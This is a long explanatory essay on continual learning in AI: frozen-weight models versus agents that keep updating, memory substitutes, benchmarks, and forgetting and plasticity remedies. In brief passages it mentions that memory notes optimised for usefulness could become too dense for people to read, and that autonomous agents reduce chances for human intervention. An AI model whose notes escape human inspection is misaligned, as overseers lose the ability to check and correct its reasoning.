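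Sutton and Javed doubt that experience before release can be enough. Sutton told Sequoia that any simulator is a small world that leaves out things like the wear in a robot's motors and the contents of other people's minds. The interviewer objected that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and correcting the places where the simulator differed from the road, and asked why the agent could not do this itself. His point is strong for jobs where nobody will pay a team of engineers to do this work, but the self-driving example suggests that people can do much of it when there is such a team.

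Silver and Sutton also argue that a fixed system can become badly suited to a world that has changed, for example because hardware fails, a pandemic alters how people live, or a discovery transforms a technology. They want agents to have a continuous stream of experience lasting years. A health assistant, for instance, might follow a user's sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice. Its reward would come from measured results such as resting heart rate, not from an expert's opinion of the advice beforehand.

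Silver and Sutton accept that agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make AI harder to interpret. They also expect some safety benefits. A learning agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, and users' feedback could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. Experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow self-improvement. Feedback helps only if the agent draws the right lesson from it, and Silver and Sutton say perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

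### Memory or weights

The bit stream is also the basis for the main objection to the argument. "Guess the last bit" is a fixed rule that works in a changing world because it uses a memory, and only the memory changes.

Even the best possible predictor for this stream is a fixed rule. It keeps one number, p, the probability that the stream is in the regime where ones are common. After seeing a 1, it calculates

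q = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

new p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)

The first line updates p on the new bit, and the second allows for a possible swap of regimes. After a 0, the 0.9 and 0.1 in the first line switch places. The machine guesses 1 whenever p is above 0.5. Starting from 0.5, a single 1 raises p to 0.892 and a second raises it to 0.977. The formula stays the same however often the regimes swap. A frozen model could do much the same if its context or notes contained the recent bits. The argument therefore shows that some part of the system's state has to change, but not that the weights do.

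Silver and Sutton allow for this in a footnote, writing that adaptation may happen by any means, including changes to the weights and learning in context. The mathematics of Lewandowski and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because it groups the weights with everything else the agent remembers as part of its internal state.

It also matters whether old situations come back. In *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems*, Pisupati and Niv imagine a grocery shop that moves its cookies. A shopper can forget the old shelf if the move is permanent, but should remember both places and work out which one applies if the move lasts only until building work ends. The bit stream is like the temporary move because its two regimes keep returning, so a model that learned both in training only has to identify the current one.

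The reply is that nobody can prepare a model for every regime in a big world. The formula above works because its designer knew there were two regimes and knew all three probabilities. If the stream began to repeat a pattern of seven bits, p would be of little use. The designer could extend the formula to cover that pattern, but not every pattern the world might produce.

Memory is limited as well. Suppose there are 1,000 such streams, each with its own regimes, and the machine can remember 100 bits. If it copies the last bit on 100 streams and guesses on the rest, it is right 53.1% of the time. But if its current job involves only 100 streams, it can use all its memory on those and be right 81.4% of the time, then reassign the memory when the job changes. Sutton similarly describes continual learning as fitting the approximation to the part of the world the agent is in. Leung's *Learning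 in a Small/Big World* reaches a related result in economics. With bounded memory, the best way to learn is almost Bayesian when the world is small compared with the memory, and far from Bayesian when it is large. In a large world, some apparent errors, such as neglecting correlations, can be the best policy.

Reassigning memory still leaves the weights alone. The conclusion that the weights must change needs a further premise, that they can hold something useful which context and notes cannot. Sutton and Javed think they can. Sutton says that training the weights created a model's concepts, and that a system should be able to go on creating them. Javed accepts that some learning can stay in the context, but gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, and over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. It is hard to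 imagine a written note replacing that practice. But the example comes from a brain, which has no frozen weights to compare with, and it is better evidence about bodily skill than about a job such as programming, where people write a great deal down.

### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to build systems of this kind at a new company, Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data. The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible with present technology, since the memory alone would probably use more than 20 watts, but he thought it could be feasible in five to ten years.

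The design builds on Sutton's Oak architecture. According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the summary of a conference talk, every component keeps learning, and each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. Most weights would change very little, so a new example would affect only the relevant parts of the network. Oak Lab's first research post addresses a related problem, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Standard training adjusts all the weights in response to an error, and so learns noise. Oak Lab's method, NetworkIDBD, gives credit only to signals that help with prediction, and in the company's tests it learned the real pattern where standard training failed. Sutton also wants to keep adding new random units to the network, a method called continual backpropagation.

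Javed expects that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, because it has to learn how to learn at the same time as it learns everything else. So there is not yet a large system that would show whether learning in the weights works better than a frozen model with a good memory. Silver is pursuing a similar aim at another company, Ineffable Intelligence, which is working with NVIDIA on infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning.

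Sutton and Javed accept training before release, but Javed said their one big disagreement with other developers was over ending the learning at that point. He counted Cursor's pooled updates to Composer as continual learning, but thought them inefficient and would rather teach a personal copy. Since no system can learn everything, Sutton expects many minds with the same design, each shaped by its own experience.

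## How far models with fixed weights can go

Most AI models in use have weights that stop changing when the developer releases them, which is what Sutton and Javed object to. These models are therefore a good test of whether advanced AI has to keep developing itself. The claim that it does has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, no model with fixed weights can reach general ability, whatever notes and tools it has. On the weak version, changing the weights during use is cheaper or works better for some kinds of work. If only the weak version is true, a developer can still keep the weights fixed and accept higher costs or a worse product.

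A developer can copy a system that has learned a job and never change the copy, so a frozen model can have any skills that a learning system can reach. A commenter made much the same point in the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), a post by Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety. The strong version of the claim can therefore only be about what happens after the copy is made, when the job changes or somebody assigns a new one.

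### Substitutes for changing the weights

A model with fixed weights can learn a new job through in-context learning, which works on whatever fits in the context window. The largest windows hold about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, which would take a person fifty hours to read at 250 words a minute. But an assistant that took in 100,000 tokens of code, messages and test results a day would fill the window in ten working days.

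Many systems deal with a full window by replacing older material with a summary, which developers call compaction. Summaries lose detail, but a very long history can also hurt performance. The effect of compacting earlier varied by model in the research group Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test in which models play the same board game repeatedly. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when it began near the limit of the window, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. Either way, the lessons are lost when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia because the model has a vast memory in its weights and another in its context, but nothing carries knowledge from the context to the weights.

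External memory outlasts the session, and a disk can hold far more notes than any context window. But the model still has to decide what to write down, find the right note months later and fit it into the window. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models in this skill. The developer would reward a model for notes that help with later tasks and penalize it for their length. Some later tasks would be unrelated to the notes, to teach the model when to ignore them. The post warns that the notes might become too dense for people to read easily. Developers would then lose one of the main advantages of notes, which is that people can inspect them.

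Tools can supply knowledge that the model lacks, such as yesterday's news or today's prices. A model that can run code can even train another model while its own weights stay fixed. If a shop asks it to forecast sales, it can write a program that fits a small statistical model to last year's figures and refits it every week. Training a separate model helps less when nobody has recorded the relevant data, such as how a particular manager prefers to hear bad news.

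Finally, the developer can do the learning instead of the model. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) based a general account of advanced AI on this idea. Drexler argued that people confuse learning with competence, because we call a child intelligent for how well it learns and an expert intelligent for what the expert can do. A machine can be competent without being able to learn. One set of AI services could design, train and test new systems, which could then translate documents or plan deliveries without being able to develop themselves. The whole collection of services would have general ability, because it could produce a new service for any new task. This approach still requires learning, but by people or systems other than the product customers use.

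The AI industry already works somewhat like this. Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested treating the series of ChatGPT models as the learner, since each release reflects complaints about earlier ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how developers mix new training material with old so that the model keeps its earlier knowledge. But retraining is slower than correcting a model in a chat, and one model for all customers can't adapt much to one firm's private habits. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that notes, retrieval and occasional retraining on both might be enough, and that the obstacle may be the expense of updating weights often, or differently for each user.

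### Research results and paid work

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Decades of earlier work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and that outside researchers have independently re-proved the faster method. But a result from inside a company is uncertain evidence about models with fixed weights, because nobody can tell from a proof whether the system's weights changed during the search. In some mathematical systems they do. AlphaProof kept training on variations of the contest problems during the 2024 Olympiad, and the method in *Learning to Discover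 at Test Time* keeps training a model on the single problem it is trying to solve.

Work by outsiders with a released model is better evidence. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points of a network. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Using a released model in the ordinary way doesn't change its weights, so a model with fixed weights almost certainly produced these ideas.

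However, mathematics suits frozen models unusually well, because a researcher can state an open problem in full and the solver needs no experience of the researcher's department. Paid work is a harder test. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

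This is a large rise in thirteen months, and it came without agents learning on the job. Developers trained and released new models, much as Drexler described. But each freelance project comes with its own brief and files, so an agent can start it without knowledge from earlier projects. The index doesn't measure whether an agent does better on its tenth project for a client than on its first, as an employer would expect of a new employee.

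### Tests of learning from experience

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) scored AI models on ten broad human mental abilities, drawn from a century of research on intelligence tests. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on one of them, storing long-term memories. The blog post *Continual Learning* concludes that nobody can forecast when general AI will arrive, because this ability shows no upward trend to extrapolate.

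The score of zero depends partly on what Hendrycks and colleagues chose to count. They regard long contexts and document retrieval as workarounds that can give an illusion of memory. Their score fairly describes a model on its own, but an employer cares whether the model can do the job with the workarounds. *Continual Learning* also points out that remembering an event is different from learning from it. A home robot might record every time it waters each plant but never work out which plants need less water.

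Continual Learning Bench measures the second of these. In one of its six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database has cryptic column names and stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

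Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a reset before every question. They then calculate

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

using average rewards. If a system averages 0.40 with resets and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. It has captured a quarter of the improvement that was theoretically available. That is about what the best system achieved across the six tasks:

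| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with automatic compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
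| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

With both models, the notepad gained less than the plain history. Mem0 matched the history on gain, though its total reward was lower, and the margins of error are wide. In an August 2026 talk, Asawa described how the learning went wrong. One agent forecast too many bed frame sales, overcorrected, and then returned to its first forecast instead of trying a figure in between. Another decided that some new data belonged to a different study, which did not exist. Asawa suspects that systems have more trouble revising a belief once they have written it down and become confident in it.

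These results show that the substitutes worked poorly in the spring of 2026, but not that learning in the weights would have worked better, because Asawa and colleagues tested no system that updates its weights. Even a perfect learner could not reach 100%, because it would need some queries to discover how the database works. Each sequence also had only a few dozen problems, and plain context may do worse over hundreds.

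Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat across 30 playthroughs of the opening days of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game. Each model could complete up to 21 objectives and carried lessons forward only through its notes and compaction summaries. The models kept choosing similar decks and took avoidable damage. A strategy guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so their own poor notes were not the whole problem.

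By October the results had changed. Epoch AI compares a model's best score at the end of ten playthroughs with its best score when it gets only two. On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Their weights were still frozen, so they could learn only through notes and summaries, but they used these better than earlier models had. GPT-6 Astra also overtook the median human player, partly by exploiting one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty. Epoch AI then banned the card, although the best human player had used it too.

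Models with fixed weights still show signs of a limit. Epoch AI stopped running 18-playthrough trials because the extra practice made little difference, whereas people can keep improving at the game for dozens of playthroughs. An outside audit of the July version found that agents left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of strategy.

Learning through notes also affects safety. Epoch AI pointed out in July that it is harder to show before release that a system lacks a dangerous capability if the system could acquire it afterwards. This is true whether the new capability is in the weights or in a notes file, so a developer who freezes the weights still has to test what the system can teach itself.

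### Learning on the job

The best-known argument that continual learning is the missing capability draws on Dwarkesh Patel's experience of using AI models for work. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described spending perhaps a hundred hours on small language-model tools for producing the show. He concluded that large companies were slow to adopt AI because the models lacked basic capabilities, which made it hard to get humanlike labour out of them, and not because managers were unwilling to change.

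The essay compared this to teaching the saxophone. A student normally blows a note, hears how it sounds and adjusts. Teaching a language model is like sending each student away after the first mistake, writing down what went wrong and handing the page to the next student, who has never played. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) later added that the companies were spending heavily to train particular skills into their models before release. He argued that this would be pointless if they were close to a system that could learn those skills at work as people do.

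Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed in an interview with Patel in February 2026, saying that continual learning might not be a barrier. He argued that broad training gives a model more knowledge than any newcomer has, and that a long context can supply what is particular to the job. For example, a coding model can read in the whole codebase that a new programmer would take months to learn. He regarded longer contexts as an engineering problem, and thought developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Patel objected that software is a special case because a codebase already records most of what a newcomer has to know, while a video editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy isn't written down anywhere.

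Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November, Patel instead expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, as *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) explains. But Patel still did not share Amodei's view of learning. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeated that missing learning abilities make current models less productive, and called it totally wrong to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

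The two views are compatible if AI research, like mathematics, is a field where models can make a lot of progress without learning on the job. Models with fixed weights might then help invent the continual learners that replace them. In that case, continual learning would not be necessary for very advanced AI research, but it could still arrive soon afterwards.

### Whether context can hold new concepts

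Amodei's view assumes that a model can learn what it needs by reading. Byrnes denies this for anything conceptually new. He first argues that a model wouldn't pick up people's way of learning from pretraining, which teaches it to imitate text by people. In his example, one network learns to play the video game Breakout over a million rounds of weight changes, while a second network trains to imitate it. Once the second network's weights are frozen, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes through its temporary activity alone, which Byrnes thinks is impossible in practice.

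Some researchers have trained models on the learning histories of other systems and reported that the models learned how to learn. Byrnes suspects that the models only copied what those systems had discovered, as a person might beat a video game quickly after watching a friend work out the trick. A simple test would be to cut off the training data well before the original system reaches its best play and see whether the model improves beyond anything in that data.

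The argument about context depends on how language models are built. A model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer builds on the ones below. At the next token, the bottom layers can't see what the top layers worked out for the last one, except through the words the model wrote. Byrnes imagines removing everything about linear algebra from a model's training data and then putting textbooks on the subject in its context. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A student learns these in turn over several weeks, and the connections in her brain change as she goes. The model must start over at every token, with only as many steps as it has layers. Byrnes predicts that it would fail to solve new problems in linear algebra, even if its context also held the notes of the mathematicians who founded the subject.

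A commenter called Alex replied that a model can get around the limit by writing. Once its top layers have worked out what a matrix is, the model can write an explanation, and its bottom layers can then start from the conclusion. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's own notes would only be a few more pages of textbook. Alex thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own bottom layers, and to try another when one fails. This could be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. Alex also doubted that automating AI research requires inventing anything so deep, since the field's main concepts are already in the training data.

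Nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes the closest test, a benchmark by Tencent and Fudan University (unrelated to Continual Learning Bench). Its 1,899 tasks depend on knowledge found only in the context, such as the laws of a fictional country or the rules of an invented game. When it launched in early 2026, the best model solved fewer than a quarter of them. This result gives Byrnes some support, but the models tested are now old, and failing to apply a long set of rules is different from being unable to form a concept.

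The mathematical results of 2026 are also hard to interpret. Byrnes had cited mathematicians who said that language models did not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. Models have since proved famous conjectures, which makes it less plausible that they can only repeat familiar arguments, but a proof can settle an old question with existing concepts. Stronger evidence against Byrnes would be a model with fixed weights that invented a body of new concepts in its notes and was still building on it fluently months later.

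### How the two claims fare

The strong claim is true under some definitions of general intelligence. *Real AGI* counts learning from continuing experience as part of fully general intelligence, because a mind that can think about anything must be able to think about topics outside its training. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and drop generality as a goal. They argue that people are specialists who are good at adapting to a narrow range of tasks. Even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is poor at chess compared with a computer. They would judge AI by how quickly it learns new skills, with the aim that it surpass people at any task people can do and also do useful tasks they can't.

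Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objected that human brains are general, since with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data.

Neither definition requires the weights to change during use. *Real AGI* lists the context window and stored text among the machine counterparts of human memory, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't require a particular architecture. Their leading example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which people trained only to predict the shapes of proteins and which doesn't learn from its users. If the measure is speed of learning, a model with fixed weights that masters a game from its notes can score well, and so can a developer who trains a new specialist quickly.

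The remaining support for the strong claim is Byrnes's argument that models cannot learn some concepts from context, however good the notes. This is a serious argument about how current networks work, and no experiment has refuted it. But his prediction concerns deeply new concepts, which few jobs require. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen, and models got better at learning from notes between July and October 2026. Both trends suggest that models with fixed weights can improve further before they reach any such limit. Developers currently have no good reason to think that general ability requires weight changes.

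The weak claim is much more plausible, although there is little direct evidence for it. The clearest commercial case, Cursor's retraining of Composer, brought improvements of only a few percent. Asawa expects one or two more years of easy progress with notes and context, but thinks learning in the weights will work better in the long run. Asawa would start again with models trained from the outset to learn, because current ones may have become too resistant to change.

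Cost may limit models with fixed weights before lack of ability does. Suppose an assistant has 200,000 tokens of notes about a company and loads them at the start of 50 sessions a day. It processes ten million tokens a day just to reload those notes. Caching can make repeated text cheaper to process, and retrieval can load fewer notes but may miss the one that matters. Training the lessons into the weights would remove most of that daily reading, but the developer would then have to store, test and secure a different set of weights for every customer.

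## How neural networks keep learning, and why they forget

Training lessons into a model means storing and testing separate weights for every customer. It can also erase abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If training on new material continues long enough, the model may get worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

### How a new lesson damages an old one

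In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. Three years later Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums involving the number one, and then sums involving two. Learning the second set destroyed the network's ability to do the first, although the old answers were still correct. People forget too, but much less, so McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that the network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn both if their examples are mixed together.

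A network with two weights shows what goes wrong. It multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

In task A the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3. Training raises w₁ to 3. It leaves w₂ at its starting value of 0, because w₂ doesn't affect the answer when the second input is 0.

In task B both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 1. The network outputs 3, which is 2 too high. The slope of the squared error is 4 for each weight, so a step size of 0.1 lowers both weights by 0.4, to 2.6 and −0.4. The answer to B improves from 3 to 2.2, while the answer to A worsens from 3 to 2.6. Further steps take the weights to 2 and −1, at which point the network answers task B correctly but answers 2 to task A instead of 3.

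Weights of 3 and −2 would have solved both tasks. Training on task B did not reach them because the gradient for B contains no information about task A. It split the correction evenly between the two weights, although only w₂ could change without increasing the error on A. If a developer alternates the tasks, the errors on A keep pushing w₁ back towards 3, and the weights settle at 3 and −2. How much the network forgets also depends on how far the tasks overlap. If the inputs for B had been 0 and 1, training on B would have changed only w₂ and would not have affected performance on A.

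### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

Replay imitates this mixing by keeping some old examples and training on them alongside the new ones:

total loss = loss on new examples + loss on replayed examples

Replay is perhaps the most widely used remedy, and van de Ven and colleagues think it may be necessary for large problems. A small amount can be enough, because keeping an ability usually takes less training than acquiring it. But the developer has to store the old examples and keep processing them. If the old examples are no longer available, another model can generate substitutes, but these are only as good as the model that generates them. *Continual Learning* adds that old examples can go out of date. If a company has changed its refund policy, replaying last year's answers teaches the model the wrong policy.

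Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method that needs no store of examples from every old task. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, makes it costly to move the weights that matter most to old tasks:

total loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) × sum over i of Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is the weight's importance to that task, and λ sets how strongly to protect what the network learned from it. In effect, a spring pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. Importance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions on the old data are to a small change in the weight.

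In the two-weight network, task A gives w₁ an importance of 1 and w₂ an importance of 0. EWC therefore holds w₁ at 3 and lets w₂ fall to −2, which solves both tasks. If the springs were equal, with an importance of 1 for both weights and λ at 2, the weights would settle at about 2.33 and −0.67, and the network would get both tasks wrong.

In real tasks, a weight is rarely completely unimportant to the old task. In an example from *Continual Learning*, moving each of two weights by 1 would be best for the new task, but their importances to the old task are 1 and 4. With λ at 1, the best compromise moves them by 0.5 and 0.2, so the network learns the new task only partly and still loses some of the old one. The method also scores each weight separately, so it misses cases where two weights matter in combination.

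Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a new fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier shuffles. Holding all weights equally close to their old values preserved the first task but left little capacity for the second. With EWC, the network learned both. They then trained an agent on sets of ten Atari games, one game at a time, with later returns to old ones. A total score of 10 meant human-level play or better on every game. With ordinary training, the agent never learned more than one game and its total stayed below 1. The agent with EWC learned several, but it also had other help, including a few parameters specific to each game and a separate short-term replay memory for each.

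Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC study in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly impairs new learning. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma, because whatever preserves old knowledge also makes it harder for the network to learn.

### Networks that stop learning

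A network can also lose its ability to learn when nothing is done to protect what it learned earlier. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote, demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The researchers paired 1,000 kinds of object to form up to half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and was tested on 200 others before moving on to the next pair. The tasks were equally hard on average, and each test covered only the current pair, so a falling score meant that the network was losing its ability to learn.

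The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little or no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixels. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Changing the step size, the architecture or the training algorithm affected when the decline began but seldom prevented it.

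A second experiment used a larger, more modern network and added new kinds of picture five at a time, up to 100. The network kept training on the old kinds, so forgetting does not explain the results. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, which shows earlier learning was helping. After 40 kinds the advantage began to reverse, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

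The worst failure came from a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the experimenters changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, the ant adapted worse each time under standard training. Even when the friction stayed the same, the ant improved for about three million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing in every trial. This can happen in an unchanging environment because a learner's own behaviour changes the data it receives.

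Many units in these networks had stopped activating, others had become near-copies of each other, and the weights had often grown large. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues give a mathematical account of why training then fails. Gradient descent relies on the error surface curving in many directions to find better weights. Most of the useful curvature at the start of a new task disappears before a network stops learning.

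Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps supplying the network with fresh units. After each ordinary training step it does the following in every layer:

1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates a score of the unit's usefulness: new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at that step.
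2. It adds a tiny fraction of the mature units, those above a set age, to a running count of replacements due. With 512 mature units and a rate of 1 in 100,000, the count reaches one about every 200 steps.
3. When a replacement is due, it picks the mature unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero and resets its score and age.

The zero outgoing weights keep the new unit from disturbing what the network already does. They also give it a score of zero, so without the age limit the algorithm would replace it immediately.

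Continual backpropagation did best on the ImageNet tasks and entirely removed the loss of plasticity in the second experiment. When the researchers combined it with a slight penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving throughout. The penalty alone also helped in many cases, so neural networks do not inevitably lose plasticity. But Dohare and colleagues tested no large language models, because a systematic study would have needed too many expensive training runs.

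### Does scale solve the problem?

Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field's focus on small networks led it to study the wrong problems. The stages of a large language model's training differ greatly, so if forgetting or loss of plasticity were severe at this scale, the later stages would either erase what the earlier ones taught or fail to teach anything.

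Lampinen offers several reasons why they don't. In wide networks the gradients for different tasks overlap less, as they would in the two-weight example if task B used only the second input. Pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch, and the benefit grows with model size. An ability that seems lost often survives in the inner layers, and retraining the output layer can restore it fairly easily. Some researchers also think loss of plasticity comes partly from switching abruptly between artificial tasks, and that a network would stay plastic if its surroundings changed gradually. Dohare and colleagues' own results partly support the argument about size. On shuffled digits, networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity, though even those with 10,000 lost some.

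According to Lampinen, large models still lack cumulative learning, in which each skill makes the next one faster to learn. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they do not learn a new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest. If notes, retrieval and occasional retraining cannot close this gap, Lampinen thinks the solution may require removing the sharp boundary between context and weights, a boundary that brains don't have.

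The argument from training stages is convincing for how developers train models now, with huge, varied datasets and tests along the way. It is weaker for a deployed model that learns from one customer's corrections, which are few and all of one kind. In experiments of that sort, standard training still badly damages language models with one to seven billion weights, though the damage may be smaller in larger models.

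### Writing new knowledge into language models

Researchers have tried to reduce this damage by improving the material the model trains on and by restricting which weights can move.

Training a model directly on a new passage teaches it very little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) found that a model with seven billion weights correctly answered 32.7% of questions about a set of passages before training on them, and 33.5% after training on each passage. Their system, SEAL, has the model write its own study notes, such as a list of what the passage implies, and trains it on them. It updates only LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust the original ones. To improve the notes, the researchers had the model write several versions, trained a copy on each, and reinforced the version that led to the best answers.

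After two rounds of this, accuracy rose to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a separate experiment, the researchers picked visual puzzles that the model could solve with the right training settings, and SEAL chose the settings itself, including the step size. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and 100% with settings that people had worked out. SEAL therefore develops itself in the sense that it chooses how it learns, although it chooses from options that people wrote.

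SEAL has no defence against forgetting. When it learned passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined but did not collapse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that measures how much each proposed update would make the model forget, then accepts, scales down or rejects the update.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, update all the weights but choose the training signal so that the model has to change less. They use one model in two roles. Suppose a programmer has corrected a function that a coding assistant wrote. The "teacher" receives the request together with the corrected function, and the "student" receives only the request. The student writes an answer, and training then moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The aim is to minimise

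E[log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, c)]

where x is the request, c is the demonstration, y is an answer the student wrote, and π gives the probability of that answer. The result is zero when the student answers without the demonstration just as the teacher does with it. (A related measure of the difference, with the two roles swapped, trained better in practice.) Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model copy somebody else's wording, whereas here it adjusts answers that it would have written anyway.

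After training on chemistry questions, the model scored as follows:

| Training method | New chemistry questions | Average of six older tests | Following instructions (one of the six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 65.5% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2% | 53.4% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then repair training | 66.0% | 60.2% | 52.9% |
| Self-distillation | 70.2% | 64.5% | 66.8% |

With self-distillation, models learned more and forgot much less, and one model learned three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. But the losses were uneven, which the averages don't show. Even with the best method, the model's score on following instructions fell by 7.5 points, and ordinary fine-tuning cut that score by more than half.

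The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It then answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly and 98% of questions that depended on the new facts indirectly. When they instead left the weights unchanged and gave the model the right article, it scored 91% and 100%. This comparison favors retrieval, because a real system has to find the article first, but it shows that good training had only just reached about the same accuracy as supplying the article. Self-distillation also took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and it did worse than fine-tuning on a model with three billion weights, which was too weak to be a good teacher for itself.

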